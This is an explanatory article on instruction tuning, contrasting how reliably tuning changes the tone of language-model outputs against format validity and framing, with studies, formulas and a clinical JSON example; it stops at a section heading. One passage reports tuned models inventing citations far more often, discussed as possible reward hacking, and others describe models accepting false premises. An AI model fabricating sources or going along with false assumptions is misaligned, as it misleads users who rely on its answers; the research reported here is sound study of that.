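# Why instruction tuning improves the tone of language model outputs but not reliably their structure or framing

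## What are tone, structure and framing, and how is a language model tuned?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to answer requests. Developers start with a model that can only continue a piece of text and train it further on requests paired with good responses. They usually then add training in which people or programs judge the model's outputs. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are made this way. Their answers are almost always polite, but they less reliably produce output that a program can read or keep their answers consistent when someone rewords a question. This difference matters when judging a training method by its results, because readers notice a pleasant tone first.

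### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. For any run of tokens it gives a probability to each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer is a long series of single picks. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the separate predictions:

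$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them on a vast body of text, mostly web pages, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model.

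Nothing in pretraining distinguishes requests from other text. *What is instruction tuning?*, an IBM explainer by Bergmann, gives the example of a base model that might complete the prompt "teach me how to bake bread" with "in a home oven". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a real example, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned assistant, also named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

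Supervised instruction tuning comes first. Each training example is a request $x$ and a response $y$ written by a person or by another model, and training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token, $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it. This is the pretraining loss, except that developers usually leave the request's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users type. The loss measures how closely the model matches the example, token by token. A low probability on a closing bracket adds exactly as much to the loss as the same low probability on an adjective, although only a wrong bracket can make the output useless to a program.

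This stage doesn't need many examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts for it when building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, though later open recipes use around a million.

Preference optimisation replaces the model answer with a judgement. A person, or a language model standing in for one, sees two responses to the same request and picks the better. The usual mathematical account, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score $r$ and turns the difference between scores into a probability:

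$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice; a lead of 2 means about 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model learns the scores from many such comparisons. The assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves.

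This stage rewards a whole response that a judge prefers to another whole response. A fault counts only to the extent that the judge notices it and minds. InstructGPT's judges were about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A judge who is weighing everything else in a response may not notice a missing comma in a block of data.

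Safety fine-tuning applies the same supervised loss or preference comparison to harmful requests, with an example or preferred response that declines or redirects. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty and style among the behaviours that preference training encourages, so the same judgements often shape both safety and manner. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses less human labelling. In *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) describe the model criticising and revising its own outputs against written principles, with the criticisms used as the training signal. Training for helpfulness alone does not teach a model to refuse. InstructGPT's developers put helpfulness first during training and left refusals for later work, and InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than the untuned GPT-3 when users requested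 it.

Training against a checker removes the judge altogether. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program tests each output $y$ and returns a value $v(x, y)$, which was 10 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[v(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

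The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half set explicit constraints on the output, and a separate program checked each type of constraint. An output that almost meets a constraint receives the same reward as one that ignores it. On IFEval, a test of such constraints, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose modestly after this stage, from 81.1 to 82.4.

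Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, summarises the stages this way: supervised tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and a checker teaches judgement. This is roughly right if "form" means the general shape of an answer, not perfect syntax such as closing every bracket. Real pipelines also don't run through the stages just once. Lambert describes recipes up to 2026 that loop through many rounds, or train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one.

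### A worked example

Suppose a clinic's software sends a model this note: "Metformin 500 mg twice daily since 2023. Dry cough since 2 March. Started lisinopril 10 mg once daily on 20 March." The reply must contain only JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. It must list each medicine's name, its dose in milligrams as a number and its doses per day as a whole number. The doctor also asks, "Which drug should replace the lisinopril that caused her cough?" The answer must go in a text field called "comment".

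The cough began 18 days before the patient's first tablet of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, so the doctor is wrong to assume that the drug caused it. The assumption is natural, because lisinopril does give some patients a dry cough.

Here is a courteous answer:

```
Of course! I'm sorry to hear about the cough. Here is the list:

{"medicines": [
   {"name": "metformin", "dose_mg": "500 mg", "times_per_day": 2},
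   {"name": "lisinopril", "dose_mg": "10 mg", "times_per_day": 1},
 ],
 "comment": "The cough began before the lisinopril, so the
 lisinopril cannot have started it."}

I hope she feels better soon!
```

This would serve the doctor well, but the software would get no data from it, because a JSON parser stops at the first letter of "Of course". Removing the greeting and the good wishes would not make it valid, because JSON forbids the comma after the last medicine and the line break inside the comment. Even with those fixed, the doses would be text instead of the numbers requested.

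And here is a valid one:

```
{"medicines": [
   {"name": "metformin", "dose_mg": 500, "times_per_day": 2},
   {"name": "lisinopril", "dose_mg": 10, "times_per_day": 1}
 ],
 "comment": "Losartan is a common replacement when lisinopril
 causes a cough."}
```

The software would file this without an error, because the comment is on a single line and is broken here only to fit the page. The comment is true as a general statement, but it does not correct the false cause. The patient may be taken off a drug that suits her while nobody looks for the real source of the cough.

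### Tone, format validity and two senses of framing

Tone is the manner of a response, including its politeness, register, opening phrases, hedges and the wording of its refusals. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply and a warm one both recommend practice and rest, but they word the advice differently. Researchers can measure tone separately from content. *Becoming self-instruct*, a 2023 study of how little tuning an assistant needs, trained a classifier to detect an assistant's tone and tracked shifts in meaning separately.

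Structure here means format validity, which is whether an output meets every stated structural rule so that a program can use it. Programmers call a formal list of these rules, covering the fields, their types and their limits, a schema. Validity is different from visible organisation. A neat bulleted list of the patient's medicines would look well structured but still fail the clinic's parser. Tuning does increase visible organisation. When Lambert compares two versions of Tülu 3 70B on the same question, the version with only supervised tuning writes plain paragraphs, while the version with preference training adds headings, bold type and numbered lists.

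Framing has two senses, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other. A framing effect is a change in a model's answer caused by a rewording that leaves the relevant facts the same, so detecting one takes at least two prompts. If the model answers "no" to "Did the lisinopril cause her cough?" but recommends losartan when the doctor assumes that it did, the wording has changed the answer even though the note is the same. The rewording can also be less leading. *prompt framing changes llm performance and safety*, a forum post, collects cases in which a phrase such as "take a deep breath" raised scores on a mathematics benchmark and appeals to authority drew more compliance with harmful requests.

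Response framing is how a response presents a matter through what it assumes, emphasizes or leaves out. A single output can show it, as the losartan comment does. A model that recommended losartan under every wording of the question would have no framing effect, but its response framing would be consistently bad. Response framing is also distinct from refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores the two on separate scales because a model can refuse less often while slanting its answers more.

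### The claim, and what would count against it

InstructGPT was an early example of this pattern. Labellers preferred its outputs to those of the untuned GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Yet Ouyang and colleagues reported that it hedged too much on simple questions, did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, and went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories in a measured, scholarly voice. They suspected that the model hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility, and that it accepted false premises because the training set had few prompts containing them.

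The claim is that ordinary tuning, by examples and preference judgements, changes tone strongly on nearly every kind of prompt, while its effect on format validity and framing is less consistent and sometimes negative. This is weaker than the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which alignment mainly teaches style and format, and abilities come from pretraining. It is also weaker than the conclusion of *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of political bias in one model family, that alignment training produces surface compliance and leaves partisan structure in place inside the model. The claim is compatible with real gains in structure. InstructGPT, for example, followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did.

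The contrast between tone and structure would not hold if models with only ordinary tuning almost always produced valid output for unfamiliar schemas, or if tone proved just as fragile as structure. The claim about framing would be weakened if tuned models regularly changed their answers less than their own base models did when prompts were reworded, and corrected false assumptions about as dependably as they were polite.

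If training against a checker improves structure, that would refute the claim that training cannot teach structure, but it would be consistent with the narrower view that structure improves when the reward tests for it. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema, is not evidence either way because it can also force valid output from a base model.

### What a base-to-assistant comparison can show

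Many studies test tuning by comparing a base model with the assistant that its developer released, which shows the combined effect of every training stage between the two. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), for instance, tested models under a constraint that blocks tokens their usual answers depend on. The constraint improved the output of the base Qwen-2.5-7B by 7.1% and worsened that of its released assistant by 48.1%. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, but the released assistant has also been through preference training, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the decline.

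Sometimes a study's choice of models helps narrow down the cause of an effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that assistants from three families were worse than their base models at making random choices in stated proportions. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.3, had supervised tuning but no RLHF, according to its developer's public description, so RLHF cannot be necessary for this decline.

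A better remedy is to test the model after every stage. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) points out that closed developers do not release these intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so this work relies on open families such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used another open set of checkpoints to measure how varied a model's possible continuations were on a story-writing task. Supervised tuning reduced the variety most, leaving the measure at 2.35. Applying DPO next lowered it to 2.17, and applying a reinforcement-learning method instead lowered it to 2.19, a difference far too small to attribute to the choice of method.

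Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so even comparing checkpoints from a single sequence can't fully separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore trained models along five routes, including the same two later stages in both orders. The names of released models can also mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 Instruct, a plain chat model, began its supervised tuning from a checkpoint already trained to reason at length.

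Even before instruction tuning, a base model's outputs can reflect instruction data and the examples in its prompt. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately put instruction data into the last part of base training. Base models also tend to need worked examples in the prompt to answer questions consistently, and they can copy the formatting of those examples. To separate that influence, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) ran its base models twice, once with lists and emphasis in the examples and once with the same content without that formatting.

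In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tracked the rate of invented citations across base, supervised, preference-trained and reinforcement-trained checkpoints, and found that it rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with tuning. A prompt that asked for sources raised the rate sharply in tuned models but not in the original base models. Naboulsi still could not tell whether training had rewarded fabrication or the models were simply doing as the prompt asked. Settling that would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

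## What does instruction tuning change in a model's answers?

After training on a thousand examples or fewer, a base model answers requests like an assistant, keeps a helpful tone and stops when the answer is complete. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much else changes, partly because they have used the word "superficial" in different senses.

### Why manner is quick to learn

The supervised loss adds up over every token of every training response. Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for token $k$ at some position, and $z_k$ the raw score from which the model computes it. If the training response has token $y$ at that position, the loss $\ell$ changes with the score like this:

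$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[y = k]$$

The last term is 1 when $k$ is the response's token and 0 otherwise. Training moves each score against this slope, so it raises the score of the response's token and lowers the scores of all other tokens.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 training responses open with "Here", and the base model gives "Here" a 1% probability as the first word. For simplicity, suppose also that one adjustable number sets the score of "Here" at the start of every response. The slopes of the loss then add up to 1,000 × 0.01 − 300 = −290, and training keeps raising that number until the model opens with "Here" 30% of the time. If "Chihuahua" occurs in only one of the 1,000 responses, only that response raises the word's probability, and mainly for questions about small dogs.

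Real networks share their parameters across all tokens, so the separation is less clean, but similar arithmetic applies. A thousand equal pushes in one direction add up to a thousand times a single push, but in unrelated directions they largely cancel, leaving about 32 times a single push (the square root of 1,000). Greetings, hedges and closing offers of help recur in responses on unrelated subjects, so their pushes add up, while those from facts largely cancel because facts differ from one response to the next.

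Instruction tuning most easily teaches patterns that repeat across training responses, and politeness is one of them. If every training response uses the same layout, a model should learn it as fast as a greeting. A schema that changes with each request is harder, because the model must take the field names and limits from the request and can't rely on a stock set of tokens.

The changes inside the network are at least compatible with this account. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with versions that had only supervised tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a measure of similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The final layers are closest to the choice of the next word, but the location of a change doesn't show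 what kind of change it is. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the middle layers, a model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 28% under a standard method that updates all layers.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 comes from models that newer ones have far surpassed, but it shaped the debate. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They chose varied requests and deliberately uniform responses. They filtered out forum answers written in the first person, and many of the answers they wrote themselves began by acknowledging the question.

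Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many ways of writing it can already produce. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. When they increased the training data for 7-billion-parameter models up to 16-fold, they saw no gain in helpfulness. But ChatGPT graded the answers on a six-point scale whose top grade called for headings, bullet points or numbered lists,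 so the flat scores are weak evidence that the models' ability had stopped improving.

An experiment in the appendix to *LIMA* is a reason to separate style from format, which the hypothesis treats as one thing. In preliminary tests, the model answered many questions well but was inconsistent when a request specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with several named parts. After the researchers added six training examples with formatting constraints, answers to a few such requests improved greatly, and the model could even lay out a marketing plan, a type of document absent from its training examples. So the model's uniform tone had not ensured consistent structure, and a handful of examples aimed at structure helped. The check was informal and covered only visible organisation, and the researchers did not run the outputs through a parser.

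### Which tokens does tuning move?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change token by token. They gave a request $q$ to a tuned model and let it write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position $t$ they gave the base model the same request plus the tuned model's answer up to that point. They then noted where the tuned model's next token, $o_t$, stood in the base model's ranking:

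$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ in } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})$$

A rank of 1 means the base model would have picked the same token. Lin and colleagues call positions with this rank unshifted, those with a rank of 2 or 3 marginal, and those with a rank of 4 or more shifted.

On average over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In each of the three pairs of models, fewer than one token in ten fell outside the top three. In two of those pairs, the assistant had only supervised tuning, so the pattern doesn't require preference training.

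The shifted tokens mostly concerned manner. Some open a reply, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Great" and the "Of" in "Of course". "Here" and "1" often begin a list. "However", "cannot" and "sorry" appear in warnings and refusals, and "Rem" is the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were mostly unshifted. The clinic's parser in the earlier example stopped at "Of course", an opening that tuning makes more likely.

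The shift also faded as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token ranked better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions, and towards the end the base model often gave that token a probability close to 1.

These percentages are easy to over-interpret, because in this test the base model only continues an answer that the tuned model has begun. After the words "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can complete a good answer, but it might never have written those words itself. A difference of a few tokens can also change an answer's meaning. If "cannot" replaces "can" in the first line, the rest of the answer becomes a refusal, even if the base model would choose all the same words after that. Finally, a token may rank first in both models but have a probability of 40% in one and 99% in the other, which matters when the software samples tokens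 instead of always taking the top one.

If the two models differ so little, a prompt might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains a description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers in an assistant's style, about 1,000 tokens in total. LLM judges scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clarity, factual accuracy and safety. The base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written sample answers and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its tuned chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, above the 4.44 of its developer's tuned version. URIAL also added the description of the assistant, so its gain over the plain samples may not come from style alone. Lin and colleagues still thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might need tuning.

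### Tone during training

*Becoming self-instruct* tracked response tone during training. The paper uses the term only for whether an output reads as an answer or as a continuation of the request, not for politeness or register. A classifier makes this judgement, and the tone score is the share of outputs it labels as answers. When the researchers tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the score levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95 after about 8,000 examples, about 2% of the 410,000 available.

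For comparison, they asked 100 questions of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are the ultimate pet, and counted the answers that set out the options or declined to choose. This count changed mostly after the tone score had levelled off. The paper calls the later phase "knowledge infusion", which is too strong, because declining to choose between cats and dogs is not really knowledge and could also be considered part of an assistant's manner. The safer reading is that a model starts to answer early in training and keeps changing in other ways for much longer.

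Even the early part did not strictly require training, since adding a short suffix that marks where a response should begin raised the untuned LLaMA-7B's score from 0.34 to 0.75.

### Training on answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on only the responses from the LIMA examples, replacing each request with an empty string. They call this response tuning. An LLM judge then compared the model's answers with those of a model trained on the full request-response pairs, with a correction for length. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

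The response-tuned Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 43.3%, compared with 2.4% for the untouched base model. Because pretraining might have already included instruction data, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the test on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any. The win rates were 43.7% with response tuning and 4.7% without it. Fewer than a tenth of the responses restated the question, which would let the requests back in, and removing these restatements left the OLMo result almost unchanged.

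A tuned model can answer requests that it never saw in tuning because the base model could already match responses to requests. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives a request's own response a higher probability than a response written for some other request. The base Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the tuned version in 77.4%. The base model didn't produce these answers because it gave any assistant-like response too low a probability.

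Narrow training also worked to a degree. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on mathematics word problems, and 22.9% after training on poems. Training on chess games did not help, with a win rate of 2.1%. The model trained on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked for a recipe.

This last result complicates the explanation based on adding pushes. The model did not answer the recipe request in verse, as it would have if a style simply spread to everything. A distinctive style seems to carry over only to requests like those in training, while the general habit of answering carries over more widely. Ordinary tuning sets mix many kinds of request but keep the same tone throughout, which is probably why an assistant uses that tone in almost all its answers.

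Hewitt and colleagues tested how simple a sufficient change could be by writing three rules by hand and multiplying their effect into the base model's probabilities. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the response, penalised repeated tokens, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, whatever the request. With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its fully tuned counterpart, which is well under half but ten times its rate without the rules.

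### Imitating a stronger model

If manner is cheap, a weak model should be able to acquire the manner of a strong one without its abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, which they collected mainly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. (How far raters' liking for style distorts such scores is a matter for the discussion of assessment.)

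On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the broad imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was wrong throughout.

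The same study contains an exception to the claim that tuning teaches only manner. Tuning improved one ability when the examples concentrated on it. The researchers built about 6,000 examples of a single task, answering factual questions of the sort people look up on Wikipedia. Training on those alone raised accuracy on that task well above the base model's and brought it near ChatGPT's.

### Do more examples add only polish?

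Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made the critics' case with supervised tuning on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for each task. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

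$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, about 1.15 for an illustrative $b$ of 5. Each added example raises the score by less than the one before, but the score keeps rising past a thousand examples.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes in Llama-3-8B's responses that had a wrong final answer. The model's training responses all broke the problem into smaller questions, answered them and marked the final answer in the same way. Errors in this style and format had mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of several thousand.

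Format settled as fast as style, but it was identical in every training example. It repeated as reliably as a greeting, so it should be just as quick to learn. This finding therefore need not count against the contrast between tone and structure. The experiment does not show whether a model would learn as quickly to follow a format that first appears in the request.

An LLM judge sometimes prefers answers for their style even when they are less accurate. In one comparison, two Llama-3-8B models were each trained on 1,000 examples, one on LIMA's data and the other on problems similar to those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the other solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to those problems 84.4% of the time and the other model's only 0.24% of the time. On multi-step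 factual questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, and Lambert raised a similar objection in 2025. The literature review in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concluded that much of the difference between base models and assistants is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but that the ability to reason may not be superficial in the same way.

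### Measuring how superficial a change is

Part of this dispute is about definitions. If having a capability means reaching top performance after a few examples, the critics have refuted the hypothesis for many tasks. If it means that most of what the task requires is already in the pretrained weights, slow improvement refutes nothing. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the loose terms with a length in bits. To say how complex a task $T$ is for a target score $\delta$, they ask how long a program $P$ must be, at a minimum, to reach that score:

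$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

In the expression with $\theta$, the program can also use a pretrained model's weights, which don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program from scratch but only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

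No one can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many and kept the shortest one they found, whose length is an upper limit on the true minimum. Some of their programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained compressed training examples with code to train on them, or a compact set of extra weights.

Pretrained models started between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of around 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. This partly reconciles the two camps, because a model can gain a lot from very little information and still fall well short of its best possible score.

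Post-training, meaning all the tuning stages together, mainly made good performance easier to reach. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on mathematics and 25 million to reach its best on IFEval, which tests explicit constraints on an output. After post-training, using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either score. Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best IFEval result rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data included training sets for both tests, which could explain part of these improvements.

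Their measure does not distinguish style from skill. It counts arithmetic as superficial if a few hundred bytes are enough to bring it out, even though arithmetic is a skill. The results therefore support the hypothesis's claim about where abilities come from, but they do not show whether tuning mainly teaches style. They also suggest that pretraining supplies much of what a model needs to obey a constraint. The base model does not reliably obey constraints when asked, and even after post-training, SmolLM3 failed almost three in ten of the IFEval tests.

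### Does the assistant's style come from tuning at all?

One recent study challenges the premise that tuning creates the style. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in the outputs of 17 models. For each feature Mahapatra divided its frequency in a model's outputs by its frequency in a large body of mostly human text. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as the reference text does. Four base models had tuned counterparts in the study:

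| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

No difference was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concluded that alignment training does not cause the "AI voice". Mahapatra's explanation is that people mostly ask these models for formal expository writing, and that a model that has started a list or a heading tends to keep writing in that format.

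The data don't support such a firm conclusion. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, and three of the four averages more than doubled. Features vary so much that even a large effect of tuning could easily miss statistical significance. For example, tuned OLMo-1B used headings about 2,100 times as often as the reference text, and that one feature accounts for over four fifths of the model's average. The Mistral comparison also pairs a base model with a tuned model from a different release.

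The study barely tested politeness, since all 15 prompts asked for an essay or analysis and most of the features it measured were punctuation, layout or stock phrases. No model began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". The study does show that base models can already overuse some features of the assistant's style when the prompt calls for an essay. The base Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" at about 178 times the reference rate, more than any other model. Instruction data or chatbot text in its pretraining might explain that, but the study did not test for either.

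Other comparisons from 2026 find more consistent effects of tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions and found that the tuned model's output was closer in meaning to its prompt in all eight pairs. If tuning had no effect and each pair were a coin toss, all eight would change in the same direction about once in 128 tries. Overlap in vocabulary, however, rose in some pairs and fell in others.

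*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven tuned models on five kinds of writing. None matched the human mix of linguistic features, even with three human-written examples in the prompt. The study tested no base models, but it cites work from 2025 in which an untuned Llama came much closer to human writing than tuned models did.

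## What does tuning make worse while it improves tone?

Tuned models often give answers with much less content when a user rules out commas or a friendly opening, even though most of them can write a nearly full-length answer while following the same rule. This suggests that tuning does more than add a manner on top of unchanged abilities, because otherwise asking for a slightly different manner should not make the answers worse.

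### Answers without commas

The main evidence comes from *One Token Away from Collapse*, the study in which the same restrictions helped a base Qwen model and hurt its assistant version. The researchers wrote 40 prompts that call for several paragraphs, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms". They added one of eight bans to each prompt as an ordinary sentence, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Other bans covered colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the" and a set of five linking words such as "however". The last two banned commas together with either colons or lists.

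The software blocked no tokens, so the models could break these rules. On average, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed them 94% of the time and the tuned Qwen-2.5-7B 96%. The answers were ordinary text, so the study did not test JSON or any other format that a program must read.

GPT-4o compared 320 pairs of answers from each model. Each pair contained a restricted answer and a free answer to the same prompt, in random order, and GPT-4o scored both from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly they covered the topic.

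| Tuned model | Change in comprehensiveness | Pairs in which the free answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The larger Llama's size did not prevent a loss, although the two Llamas come from different releases. In the four models with published figures for each ban, banning commas lowered the score most and banning lists lowered it least. Without commas, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell by 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers shrank from 685 tokens to 297 on average. Banning "the", which has nothing to do with layout, lowered Qwen's score by 51%. A judge's preference for bullet points therefore can't fully explain the losses.

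To check whether the shorter answers had lost content or only padding, the researchers had ten people with graduate training in science or engineering rate 960 pairs of answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers were restricted. Their scores for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the drops in GPT-4o's scores. Scores for correctness fell less, by 6% to 22%, so the main problem with the restricted answers was missing information.

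GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in free answers to eight of the prompts and found 49.8% of them in the restricted answers. This figure probably overstates the loss, because two free answers to the same question would also differ in some of their facts, and the researchers did not measure by how much. The figure also leaves out any new facts in the restricted answers. Under the list ban, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its free ones and GPT-4o scored them only 3% lower, but they contained just 59% of the original claims.

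### The same bans on base models

The researchers ran the experiment again on the base versions of three models. These are GPT-4o's average scores:

| Model | Base, free | Base, restricted | Tuned, free | Tuned, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 |

The base models changed by −8%, +7% and −11%, so the tuned models lost more in every family, and far more in Qwen. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility by making a model's ability to explain depend on a narrow set of answer templates.

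The base models, however, started from about 6 out of 10, so their scores had less room to fall. Even under the bans, the tuned Llama and Mistral scored higher than their base versions, and only the tuned Qwen scored lower. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o never judged base and tuned answers side by side. The ban on "the" lowered the base Llama's score by 23% and the tuned Llama's by 24%, while the base Mistral lost slightly more than the tuned one. The paper gives no compliance rates for the base models. If a base model kept using commas despite a ban, the ban wouldn't lower its score, which could explain part of the contrast.

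### Why do the answers shrink?

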